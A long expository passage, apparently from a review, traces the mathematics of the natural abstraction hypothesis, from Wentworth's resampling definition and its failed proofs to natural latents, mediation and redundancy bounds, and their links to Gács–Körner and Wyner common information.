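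Distributions of this form are also called *maximum-entropy* distributions, because each is the most uncertain distribution with a particular set of average values for its features. If abstractions always led to this form, a program would only need to find the local features.

On this basis, Wentworth wrote in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* that calculating abstractions from a low-level model had become "roughly-tractable", taking something like O(N³) time for a model of size N. At a billion operations a second, a model with a thousand variables would take about a second and one with a million variables about 30 years. He felt that the hard part was over, but he was not yet ready to run tests because he acknowledged that the calculation was still too slow for large models, which were the ones he expected to give interesting results.

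The post gives the O(N³) estimate in one sentence, without an algorithm. Its proofs are sketches written to what Wentworth called physics-level rigour. He expected them to contain subtle errors that a mathematician could patch.

### What failed

*Natural Abstractions* reports, based on discussions with Wentworth, that by March 2023 he had concluded that his proof of the locality theorem was wrong and that the theorem itself might be false. A proof of the maximum-entropy form, which he had mentioned in a 2022 update on his research plans, had also failed, and he now thought that form was 80% likely to be false.

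The 80% applies only to the claim that the low-level variables follow a maximum-entropy distribution given the information that resampling conserves. It does not apply to the resampling definition, the natural abstraction hypothesis, or the 2021 exponential-family theorem, which Lang proved formally for the review. The review gives no figure for the locality theorem.

A ring of six beads shows how locality can break. Each bead is red, green or blue, neighbouring beads always differ, and all 66 colourings that obey this rule are equally likely. The distribution factors over the ring because the only rule concerns neighbours. A clockwise step from red to green, green to blue or blue to red counts as a forward step, and any other clockwise step counts as a backward step.

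Suppose we now redraw one bead. If its neighbours have different colours, only one colour is possible, so nothing changes. If its neighbours have the same colour, the bead can take either of the other two colours. One choice gives a forward step followed by a backward step, and the other gives the same steps in reverse order. Resampling therefore conserves the number of forward steps around the ring.

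Suppose this number is three, and two opposite beads are both red. Each half of the ring goes from red to red in three steps, so its steps must be all forward or all backward. If only the two red beads are known, the direction of one half gives no information about the other, but if the total is also known to be three, the halves must run in opposite directions. Given the conserved quantity, the two halves depend on each other even though the beads separating them are known, so the distribution no longer factors over the ring. Longer rings have the same problem.

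The ring also shows a faulty step in the proof sketch. The first step is that, given the conserved information, each variable is independent of all the others once its neighbours are known, which is true of every bead. The next step applies the Hammersley–Clifford theorem to conclude that the distribution factors over the graph. But that theorem requires every combination of values to have a positive probability, and a finite system can conserve something exactly only if some combinations are impossible. The ring does not settle the case Wentworth had in mind, which was infinitely large systems, where a sampler may always retain information about its starting state even though every combination is possible.

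The exponential-family theorem needs a sparse network, and without the locality theorem, nothing guarantees one. If the maximum-entropy statement is also false, a short list of local features for a program to find may not exist. The O(N³) estimate therefore lost its basis, although another method could still be fast.

Each step of the sampler takes little computation, because redrawing a variable in a Bayes net requires only the values in its Markov blanket. Finding F takes much more, because F assigns a distribution over final states to every possible initial state. Even a chunk of 20 patches of wood has 10²⁰ initial states, and the mixing time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A program can run the sampler to check whether a quantity chosen in advance, such as rotation speed, survives many redraws, but running the sampler isn't enough to list all the quantities that survive.

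Wentworth's proof of the second theorem relied on the first, so it failed too. As a partial substitute, *Natural Abstractions* argues, without using the locality theorem, that F contains the long-distance summary for every sequence of blankets. The paper does not formalize this argument and leaves open whether it can be proved. One difficulty is that neighbouring blankets often agree only approximately, so a redraw can shift the shared quantity slightly, and the shifts add up, as they do for the stick. Even if F contains all these summaries, distant parts might not be independent given F, because conditioning on a property of the whole system can create new dependence, as in the ring.

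Experiments did not make up for the missing proofs. In 2022 Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade tried and basically failed to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Wentworth also tried to calculate local abstractions in an image-generating neural network. He said this had worked quite well, but as of the 2023 review he had not written it up.

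### Finite systems and short summaries

Lang had raised two other problems in a comment on the 2022 post. In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, the sampler eventually loses all information about its starting state, so I(X⁰; X^∞) is exactly zero, even for the coin with a hundred records. This probably applies to any realistic model of a gear, since very few states are strictly impossible when there is noise. Making the system infinite avoids this result, but Lang suspected that the conserved information would then often be infinite too, in which case no small summary could hold it.

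He also pointed out that the second theorem takes F as given and, like the Telephone Theorem, does not show that the summary is short in any realistic system.

A thousand independent coins, each with one perfect record, illustrate this problem. Resampling one variable at a time conserves all 1,000 bits, so F is as long as a complete description of the coins. Yet nobody would call this list an abstraction, since each bit appears in only two places. *Natural Abstractions* suggests resampling several variables at once, to keep only highly redundant information. Redrawing a coin and its record together destroys that coin's bit. But if every coin has two records, its bit survives any redraw of two variables, so someone still has to choose how many to redraw at once. The choice hardly matters for a gear, whose speed is recorded in an enormous number of patches, but it matters much more for things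 that leave only a few traces.

### Does redundancy depend on the observer?

Natural abstractions should not depend much on the observer. Critics have argued that both of Wentworth's definitions depend on the observer's probabilities, goals and choice of variables.

Whether information is redundant depends on the choice of variables. *Natural Abstractions* describes two particles that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Suppose, for example, that both are near +10 cm or both are near −10 cm, with independent errors of 1 cm. If the variables are the two positions, either one is enough to tell which side the other particle is on, and resampling conserves that bit for an extremely long time. But the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them describe the same state, and these two variables are independent. The first redraw of the centre of mass therefore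 puts the pair on a random side, and the redundancy disappears, even though physicists use both descriptions all the time.

Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe favours some variables over others. He argued that each variable should describe one small region of space and time, and that mixing the states of distant regions makes no sense. Any relabelling within a region leaves the information unchanged. One reviewer was not convinced, because the centre of mass is a reasonable way to describe even a large number of particles. He added that many small local changes of variables can combine into one that mixes distant regions.

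Locality seems a good reason to prefer the two positions to the centre of mass. A physicist who works on the branches of the quantum wavefunction said that his field has a similar problem, which several researchers, including him, solve in the same way. The rule helps less with pencils, because each variable in that example is already a whole pencil. The observer must therefore have found the pencils before resampling can reveal what they have in common. Lang credited this concern to Erik Jenner, his co-author on the review.

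In the comment, Lang also questioned the probabilities. Redrawing a patch of metal requires a distribution for its state given the other patches. The universe may contain no real randomness, in which case the distribution describes somebody's knowledge. If an observer already knows the gear's speed, her distribution allows only one speed, so the speed the patches have in common adds nothing to I(X⁰; X^∞), whereas it adds many bits for someone who doesn't know it.

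Wentworth told another commenter that he was working with a "God's eye" model. He wanted to compute the abstractions within a given model before asking which models would suit an agent living inside it. That order is reasonable, but it postpones Lang's question. Two observers will find the same redundant information only if their distributions are similar in the relevant respects, and neither theorem gives conditions under which they will be.

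In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) suggested to Wentworth that pressure is a useful abstraction of a gas only for someone who cares about large-scale patterns, and not for someone who cares about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth disagreed. He said that pressure, temperature and volume summarize what one can learn from realistic measurements about the gas's later state, which includes the later position of any one particle. Soto objected that pressure gives no information about where a given particle is.

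Both are right, but about different things. The three quantities are a valid summary for predicting the particle's position, but not the smallest one. After enough collisions the particle is about equally likely to be anywhere in the box, so someone who only wants to predict its position needs the size and shape of the box and can ignore the pressure. Here the observer's goal determines which parts of the summary to keep, but no goal makes the particle's earlier position useful again.

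Soto then restated the position as a dependence on sensors: what an observer can measure determines which summaries are available. Wentworth agreed.

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) goes further and attributes nearly all convergence between minds to similarities between the minds themselves. For example, a mind that sees through a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". The post also describes a game on a grid of 6 by 6 pixels, which start out randomly black or white. One player scores points for turning the top half black and the bottom half white. If the player's program has to be short, it will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", whereas a program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels. Another player sees the same grid but scores points for a white rim and a black centre of 4 by 4 pixels, and will probably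 use the concepts "rim" and "centre" instead.

This is a good counterexample to the claim that any two minds in the same environment will share their concepts, but not to the resampling definition, because the pixels start out independent and so contain no redundant information. The concept "top half" comes from the scoring rule rather than the grid.

Finished boards, by contrast, can contain highly redundant information. Suppose one of the two players has played perfectly, but an onlooker does not know which. The two target patterns differ in 18 of the 36 pixels, and any one of those pixels reveals who played. The onlooker needs that bit of information to predict the rest of the board, whatever her goals are.

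In his reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth agreed that minds must deal with mostly the same environment to converge on the same abstractions. He did not think they need similar senses, since people cannot see infrared or radio waves but learned to use both concepts as their abilities grew. He also did not think they need similar goals or constraints, and said that a failure to converge when these differ would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. But the goals and constraints must reward fairly general abilities, and the minds must acquire those abilities. Less capable minds will use only some of the natural abstractions, and their senses and goals will influence which ones.

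The condition about general abilities weakens the test, because unless someone has decided in advance how to measure generality, a defender can explain any failure to converge by saying that one of the minds was not general enough. Wentworth made one prediction that also applies to less capable minds. He expects each environment to have a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, so that different minds use different items from one list rather than concepts that vary continuously.

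The resampling definition does not support that prediction. As *Natural Abstractions* notes, it returns all the redundant information at once and does not divide it into separate concepts. For example, a gear's rotation speed and temperature can each be estimated from many patches. Resampling conserves both, but it also conserves every weighted sum of the two. The definition gives no reason to prefer speed and temperature to any other pair of sums from which both can be recovered.

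## Natural latents: testing a candidate instead of computing everything (2022 to 2025)

Resampling was meant to derive a system's abstraction from its joint distribution. While the proofs behind it were failing, Wentworth developed an approach that starts from a guess. Someone proposes a variable, such as the temperature of a gas, and checks whether it meets certain conditions. If it does, a theorem guarantees that it contains the information an abstraction should, wherever the guess came from.

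The proposed variable is a *latent variable*, an unobserved variable added to a model to explain the observed ones, called *observables*. Formally, a latent Λ over the observables X is a rule P[Λ | X] for drawing Λ given X. Choosing a latent changes how the model explains X but not the distribution of X.

### The minimal latent

In December 2022 Wentworth asked what concept of "tree" a mind should form after seeing many trees. The concept should contain whatever one tree reveals about the others, so the trees should be independent given the concept. That condition is not enough, because a complete list of facts about every tree also meets it. Wentworth looked for the *minimal* latent, which makes the trees independent and contains only information that every other such latent also contains.

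With two observables, the minimal latent can contain only redundant information. X₁ is itself a latent that makes X₁ and X₂ independent, since X₂ adds nothing about X₁ once X₁ is known. The minimal latent can therefore contain only information that is in X₁ and, by the same argument, only information that is in X₂. So a minimal latent exists exactly when the observables are independent given the information that both of them hold in full.

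Correlated variables often have no minimal latent. Suppose two people record a coin toss and each makes a mistake 10% of the time. The records are correlated, but neither determines any feature of the other with certainty. Because they share no information in full and yet are not independent, they have no minimal latent. Wentworth proposed a weaker condition for infinite systems, which lets each finite group of variables still depend on finitely many others. But his argument that a suitable latent exists relied on the resampling theorem about distant parts, and the proof of that theorem later failed.

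### Exact independence from an early state of the sampler

*The Lightcone Theorem* (Wentworth, May 2023) gives a result about distant parts of a system that does not need the system to be infinite. The sampler starts in a state X⁰ drawn from the system's distribution. At each step, it redraws some variables, no two of them neighbours, given the current values of their neighbours. After T steps it reaches X^T, which has the same distribution as the original system. According to the theorem, any groups of variables in X^T that are at least 2T links apart are exactly independent given X⁰.

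Wentworth's proof compares the sampler with a version that never redraws a ring of variables around one group. A commenter suggested a shorter argument, which Wentworth thought would probably work. Influence travels at most one link per step, so a variable's value after T steps depends only on X⁰ and on random draws made fewer than T links away. No draw can reach both of two groups that are 2T links apart, so the groups are independent given X⁰. In a row of 1,000 patches of wood, for example, after ten steps any patches at least 20 links apart are independent given X⁰.

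But X⁰ is as detailed as the system itself. If T is small, the sampler has changed little, and X⁰ is nearly a copy of X^T. If T is large, the theorem covers few parts of the system. The opposite corners of a 100 by 100 grid are 198 links apart, so with T = 100 (2T = 200) the theorem covers no pair of patches. A useful T would have to be large enough for the sampler to erase most of the detail and small enough for 2T to fit inside the system.

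Another commenter on *The Lightcone Theorem* objected that the result only lets one ignore information that could never have mattered. Wentworth replied that the sampler also erases information that could have mattered but is usually lost in noise. He proposed dropping that information too by replacing X⁰ with its smallest summary, the distribution P[X^T | X⁰]. He considered approximating this distribution through the eigenvectors of the sampler's transition matrix, but that matrix has kⁿ rows for n patches with k states each, which leaves no feasible way to shorten the latent that the theorem guarantees.

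### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell then turned the two properties of a minimal latent into separate tests. Their September 2025 paper, *Natural Latents*, defines them as follows.

*Mediation* requires the observables to be independent given Λ. With two observables, the error is the information they still share once Λ is known:

ε_med = I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* requires each observable on its own to determine Λ. The error ε_red is the largest uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one of them, so

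H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red for every i,

where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the entropy of Λ given Xᵢ. A latent that passes both tests is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately passes them for two well-separated chunks, because a thermometer in either chunk gives the temperature, and the molecules of one chunk then reveal almost nothing more about those of the other.

If both errors are zero, then Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. This is a deterministic constraint like those in the Telephone Theorem, with the added requirement that X₁ and X₂ share no other information.

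The paper's main numerical example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because each is evidence about the bias.

One candidate for a natural latent is the bias itself. It mediates perfectly, since the flips are independent once the bias is known. But no finite number of flips determines all of its infinitely many digits, so it can pass only a looser test of redundancy, which Wentworth and Lorell used in their earlier work. This test measures how much each batch adds to what the other reveals about Λ. Here each adds about half a bit, because doubling the number of flips halves the variance of the estimate. The bias is therefore approximately natural in the looser sense, with an error of half a bit against 3.9 bits of shared information.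 With a million flips in each batch, the error is still half a bit, but the batches share almost 9 bits.

Another candidate is the median flip of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails was in the majority. The second batch almost always has the same majority, and the remaining uncertainty is only 0.058 bits on average, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to 1/2. So the median is redundant, but it mediates badly. A majority of heads doesn't distinguish a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that lands heads 90% of the time, and about 2.9 of the 3.9 shared bits remain after conditioning on the median.

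The grouping of the data also matters. The earlier post *Natural Latents* points out that two single coin flips have no good natural latent, because one flip gives little information about the coin's bias. The post uses an even weaker form of redundancy, in which all the observables but one must give nearly the same information about Λ as all of them together. A thousand die rolls meet this condition, since any 999 give almost the same estimate of the die's bias. But the resulting error bounds grow with the number of observables, so the post recommends treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another.

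### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem of the 2025 paper concerns two latents over the same observables. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′.

The exact case has a short proof. Suppose that, given Λ, Λ′ could still be either a or b. The observables are independent given Λ, so there is some chance that X₁ takes a value that implies a while X₂ takes one that implies b. But Λ′ cannot be both, so Λ must determine Λ′.

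With errors, the conclusion is that little uncertainty about Λ′ remains. Start by splitting that uncertainty in two:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁, Λ).

The last term is at most ε_red, because X₁ alone nearly determines Λ′. The information that X₁ gives about Λ′ is at most what it gives about Λ′ and X₂ together, so

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂, Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε_red.

The final step uses the fact that X₂ also nearly determines Λ′, so X₁ can add at most ε_red. Altogether,

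H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

For the coin, take Λ to be the bias and Λ′ the median. Then ε_med is 0 and ε_red is 0.058 bits, so someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant latent, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. Every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every other redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other and differ only by relabelling.

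### What it guarantees for two agents

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent mediates between the observables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

She has that guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, Bob's latent determines it because his is a mediator. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each is a mediator, so Alice's latent must be a function of each observable alone, which is the redundancy condition. With small errors, her latent has low rather than zero entropy given Bob's.

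This is a more precise form of the convergence claim in the natural abstraction hypothesis, and it does not require the agents to share goals or to store as little information as possible. But they must agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and Bob's latent must explain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so the theorem does not cover a mind that ignores part of what they share. Like the Telephone Theorem, the guarantee also does not account for how much computation this takes, so if Bob's latent is encrypted, Alice may have no practical way to recover hers from it.

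Nor does the theorem say that a natural latent exists. If it doesn't, Alice cannot have the guarantee with any latent.

### What a test costs

To test redundancy for a gear, a program can simulate the gear many times, estimate the rotation speed from each of two separate patches, and check that the estimates agree. The amount of computation depends on the precision required, not on the number of joint states of the patches.

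Mediation is harder to test. The program must show that nothing besides Λ connects the two patches, and any other connection could be a complicated function of all their variables. Calculating I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) directly requires the full table of their joint states, which is unmanageable, as it was for the chair. The only ways to avoid this are to have a formula for the distribution, accept an estimate from samples, or argue from physics that the patches have no other connection.

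The redundancy check, the half of the test that takes less computation, is still useful on its own. If a candidate is redundant, the theorem implies that every mediator contains it, even if nobody has found a mediator. So a program that runs only this check can establish that rotation speed is part of any full explanation of what the patches share, but not that it is the whole explanation.

### Building a natural latent by resampling

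Testing doesn't help someone who has no candidate. In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell described a way to construct one. Unlike the original resampling procedure, which redraws one variable at a time for as long as possible, this one redraws each observable exactly once. Every new value X′ᵢ comes from the distribution of Xᵢ given the *original* values of all the other observables:

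P[X′ = x′ | X] = Π P[Xᵢ = x′ᵢ | all Xⱼ with j ≠ i].

The whole set of new values, X′, is the latent.

If we roll one biased die in three batches of 500, we can redraw the first batch by sampling a bias that fits the other 1,000 rolls and then generating 500 new rolls with that bias. We redraw the other two batches the same way. The new rolls have about the same frequencies as the old ones, but in a different order. In general, if a natural latent exists, redrawing an observable preserves the latent, because the other observables determine it, and replaces everything peculiar to that observable. X′ then has little in common with X except the natural latent.

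The proof needs at least three observables and the looser form of redundancy, applied to each observable on its own. It limits how much worse X′ can be than the best latent available. If some latent has small mediation and redundancy errors, the redundancy error of X′ is at most a weighted sum of the two, with weights 9 and 7. If both errors are 0.1 bits, X′ has a redundancy error of at most 1.6 bits. The mediation error of X′ is never larger than its redundancy error, so the same bound covers both.

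The bound also implies that if X′ is a poor natural latent, no good one exists. Wentworth and Lorell tried this on a system of normally distributed variables with a known latent. These were the errors in bits.

| | Known latent | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.001 |
| Redundancy, from one observable | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Redundancy, from all but one | 0.030 | 0.030 |

X′ was about as good as the known latent, and much better than the theorem guarantees. But neither latent was very good by the strict test, since more than 2 bits remained unknown after seeing one observable. The theorem and the 2.131 bits together rule out any latent with both errors below about 0.13 bits.

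The construction still needs the distribution of each observable given all the others. This would be easy to compute for single patches of wood, because each patch depends only on its Markov blanket. But the observables must be large chunks, far apart, because a single patch is too small to show how the whole chair is moving, and neighbouring patches depend on each other in ways the overall motion does not explain. For three chunks of 20 patches, the table for P[X₁ | X₂, X₃] has 10⁶⁰ entries, so the exponential growth in computation that made the first definition intractable remains, except in special cases such as normal distributions.

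A program could skip the table and only draw samples of X′, by holding two chunks fixed and repeatedly redrawing everything else, including the third. This might be quick for a chair, since the fixed chunks already determine the slow-changing information, but the worst-case results rule out a guarantee that it is quick for all systems. Each sample would also be as long as the original data. For a gear, X′ is a new set of atomic motions with the same rotation speed, and someone would still have to identify the speed as the preserved quantity.

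### Tiny mixtures

The guarantee for Alice and Bob assumes that they make identical predictions. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that the guarantee can fail when the predictions are only close.

Two computer files of 1,000 random bits each illustrate the problem. Alice is certain that the files are copies of each other. Bob thinks they are unrelated, but allows a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ that they are copies. Alice's natural latent is the full 1,000-bit content of the file. Bob's is a constant, which holds no information, because under his beliefs the files share less than 10⁻¹² bits on average. Yet the difference between their beliefs is small relative to the size of the files. If the files are copies, Bob needs only 50 bits of evidence to reach even odds, and he can get them by comparing the first 50 bits of each file.

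One commenter doubted that this was a flaw, since a single decisive experiment can rightly change which concepts a scientist uses. That seems correct for Bob, who should change his mind when he sees that the files match. But it limits what the theorem can guarantee about two minds that have learned from different data, because they may predict nearly everything equally well and still have no natural latent in common.

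A later post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, gives a condition under which mixtures are harmless. Suppose a bank averages several models of share prices. If "market conditions" is a natural latent for the average and remains one when the bank changes the weights, then it is natural for each model separately. A model that produced random prices would break the condition as its weight increased. The two files also break it, because their content stops being redundant as the weight on "copies" falls.

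### Can a latent always be made deterministic?

The looser form of redundancy allows *stochastic* latents, such as the exact bias of the coin, which the observables never fully determine. The strict form requires the latent to be approximately *deterministic*. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), Wentworth showed that the strict form gives cleaner versions of the results about smallest, largest and unique latents. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell explained that an earlier version with stochastic latents had needed an ugly caveat throughout. But requiring deterministic latents might leave out many concepts that people and machines use.

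A reader suggested the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether someone has goose pimples. If both change at the same threshold temperature, you can learn almost the same thing about the room's temperature from either one, though not the exact figure. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, and whether the room is above or below the threshold is the deterministic version.

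A similar replacement works for the coin. If we divide the possible shares of heads in the first batch into ten equal bands, the latent can be the band that the actual share falls in. The first batch determines the band exactly, the second leaves about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about it, and the batches still share about 1.0 bit once the band is known. These errors add up to about 1.4 bits, compared with 1.0 bit for the exact bias under the looser test, so the deterministic latent is only slightly worse here.

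In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a prize in *$500 Bounty Problem* for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent has a small error, some deterministic one has a comparably small error. The exact version is easy to prove. If the stochastic latent has no error, the possible pairs of values of X₁ and X₂ fall into separate blocks, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The name of the block is then a deterministic natural latent.

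Four months later they announced their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the prize, but the proof was wrong. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they spent about 20 hours working through it before finding that one of its steps could increase the error without limit. The central theorem of the September 2025 paper still holds because it assumes strict redundancy.

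Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true. In a numerical search over pairs of binary variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. For variables with three values, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79, but the search became much less reliable as the number of values grew. They also came close to a proof for two fair binary variables.

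In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. He had spent about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The proof shows that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. A commenter who had independently stated the conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof also establishes his version, which makes it unlikely that the models proved the wrong statement. By late August, commenters had reported reducing the constant to 96 and showing that it cannot be below about 1.948.

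The conjecture is therefore true in principle, but a constant of 96 is too large for most practical purposes. For the coin, it guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, when a constant latent already achieves 3.9. The bound is informative only when the stochastic errors are tiny compared with the information shared. Lorell expects the true constant to be between about 2 and 5, which would make the bound useful for many more systems. He would also like a constructive proof, since the current one shows that a deterministic latent exists but gives no practical way to find it.

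The result also concerns only the *sum* of the errors. A stricter version, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. One counterexample uses a fair coin and a record of it that is wrong 10% of the time. A stochastic latent that reveals the coin on a random 1% of occasions, and is otherwise blank, mediates very slightly better than a constant and has a redundancy error of about 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates better than the constant has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals the coin more rarely.

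### Information that only some observables share

A natural latent must be recoverable from every observable. Suppose one passage appears in documents 1 and 2, and a different passage appears in documents 2 and 3. No passage is in all three, so no natural latent covers the set, although the documents have structure worth describing.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) is a rival account that allows for such cases. It explains the observables with several latent variables, each tied to the observables it helps to determine, so each shared passage can have its own latent. But the number of groups that might share something grows exponentially with the number of documents. Three documents form 7 non-empty groups, and 20 form more than a million. A program that checked every group separately would need exponentially many checks, in addition to the computation needed for the probabilities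 themselves.

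## Older measures of shared information and the exact Gaussian case (1973 to 2026)

Wentworth and Lorell's two tests for a natural latent, redundancy and mediation, each have a close precedent in information theory. In the 1970s, theorists asked how much two correlated variables have in common, and two answers besides mutual information came into wide use. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, introduce the question with two sets of pictures, one of aeroplanes and one of unicorns, all against a blue sky. The sets share the sky, so a good measure should equal the number of bits needed to describe it.

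### What both variables determine, and what explains both

Gács and Körner published their measure in 1973. It is the entropy of the most detailed feature that someone can work out with certainty from X alone and also from Y alone:

K(X; Y) = max H(f(X)), where f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1.

Suppose someone rolls a die and tells Alice whether it shows 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, and tells Bob whether it shows 1, 2–4 or 5–6. If Alice hears "1–2", Bob may have heard "1" or "2–4", so a question that both can always answer the same way must have the same answer for every roll from 1 to 4. The only such question is whether the roll was above 4, so K is 0.92 bits. The mutual information is higher, at 1.13 bits, because Bob's message also helps Alice guess among the lower rolls.

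The general method draws a dot for each value of X and each value of Y, and links two dots if their values can occur together. The shared feature is which connected piece contains the actual values. Each of the two chunks of the chair has 10²⁰ dots, so a program can't find the pieces by going through every dot.

Wyner's measure, from 1975, is the least information that a third variable must carry about X and Y to make them independent:

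C(X; Y) = min I(X, Y; Λ), where X and Y are independent given Λ.

C is also the number of shared random bits per pair that two machines need, over a long run, to produce X and Y with the right joint distribution, one printing X and the other Y. The machines can't communicate, but both receive the same random bits in advance.

Mutual information always lies between the two measures:

K(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Y) ≤ C(X; Y).

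For the left-hand inequality, let U be the feature that both variables determine. X determines U, so adding U to X changes nothing, and

I(X; Y) = I(X, U; Y) = H(U) + I(X; Y | U).

The last term is never negative, so K = H(U) is at most the mutual information. The right-hand inequality holds because X and Y are connected only through Λ, so X can't contain more information about Y than about Λ. Therefore I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Λ) ≤ I(X, Y; Λ).

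Yu and Tan show that each inequality becomes an equality exactly when X and Y are independent given U. The pictures meet this condition if the sky is the same in both and the aeroplane and the unicorn are unrelated. All three measures then equal the number of bits in the sky.

In 2026 a series of posts on LessWrong connected these measures to the two tests. Zero mediation error is Wyner's condition, so a latent with no mediation error carries at least C bits about X and Y. A latent that passes the strict redundancy test without error is a function of X alone and also of Y alone, so it carries at most K bits. The same limit holds for the looser test, which requires that X and Y each reveal as much about Λ alone as they do together, by a result that Yu and Tan credit to Ahlswede and Körner. An exact natural latent must satisfy both bounds, which is possible only if K, I and C are equal.

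### One per cent of noise

This almost never happens. Let X be a fair coin toss, and let Y be a copy of X with probability 1 − ε and a new, independent toss with probability ε. The three measures, in bits, are as follows.

| ε | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |

With ε at 0.01, the copy is still right 99.5% of the time. But all four combinations of X and Y are now possible, so all the dots are connected and the only feature on which X and Y always agree is a constant. K depends only on which combinations are possible, not on how probable they are. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states that, in general, Wyner's measure changes continuously with the distribution, unlike K.

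The same argument applies to any two correlated variables with finitely many values if every combination of values has positive probability. K is then zero but the mutual information is positive, so no exact natural latent exists. Any noise that can turn any state into any other has this effect, so realistic models will rarely have an exact natural latent.

The measure has the same problem even if Alice and Bob may occasionally disagree. Suppose Alice receives a long series of independent tosses and Bob receives the noisy copies. Each computes a string of bits without talking to the other, and the strings must match with a probability close to 1. Gács and Körner proved that the number of matching bits per toss can't exceed K as the permitted chance of a mismatch goes to zero. For the noisy coin, this number therefore goes to zero, although each pair of tosses shares 0.955 bits. A gear is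 different because its patches all carry the same rotation speed rather than being independent repetitions, so averaging over many atoms removes the noise.

K makes the noisy coin look worse than it is, though. An identity from the LessWrong posts shows how close it comes to having a natural latent. Let r_X be the information that Y adds about Λ for someone who already knows X, and r_Y the information that X adds for someone who knows Y. These are the errors of the looser redundancy test. For any latent and any distribution,

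r_X + r_Y = I(X, Y; Λ) + I(X; Y | Λ) − I(X; Y).

The proof counts the same information in different orders. Everything X and Y reveal about Λ is what Y reveals plus what X adds, so

I(X, Y; Λ) = I(Y; Λ) + r_Y.

What X and Λ together reveal about Y can also start with either one:

I(X; Y) + r_X = I(Y; Λ) + I(X; Y | Λ).

Eliminating I(Y; Λ) from the two equations gives the identity.

If Λ mediates perfectly, I(X; Y | Λ) is zero and the minimum total redundancy error is C − I. For ε = 0.01, that is about 0.04 bits, or 0.02 on each side. The best mediator is a hidden fair bit, and X and Y are each noisy copies of it, with independent error rates of about 0.25%. One per cent of noise therefore eliminates the exact natural latent but leaves a very good approximate one. By contrast, in the worst of Wentworth and Lorell's tiny mixtures, even the approximate latent disappears.

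### Two thermometers

For most distributions, nobody has a formula for Wyner's measure. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, explain that the minimization is not convex, because a mixture of two latents that each make X and Y independent generally doesn't make them independent. A program that improves its answer step by step can therefore stop at a value above the true minimum. There is a formula for *Gaussian* variables, which have a joint normal distribution.

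Take two thermometers in one room, with readings X and Y that are Gaussian and have correlation ρ. The readings share

I = ½ log₂ 1/(1 − ρ²)

bits of information, and Wyner's measure is

C = ½ log₂ (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

for positive ρ. K is zero whenever ρ is below 1. Equal features f(X) and g(Y) would have a correlation of 1, but no functions of two Gaussian variables, however complicated, can reach that unless they are constants or the variables themselves are perfectly correlated. A latent with no redundancy error is therefore independent of both readings and explains none of their correlation, which means that two imperfectly correlated Gaussian variables have no exact natural latent.

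The room's true temperature is the best exact mediator if both thermometers are equally noisy, since given the temperature their errors are independent. By the identity above, its redundancy errors add up to C − I, which simplifies to log₂(1 + ρ). Each side therefore has an error of

½ log₂(1 + ρ).

This is the value of a second reading, which divides the variance of the estimated temperature by 1 + ρ. For good thermometers this factor is almost 2, so the value is about half a bit, as it was for the two batches of flips of a biased coin.

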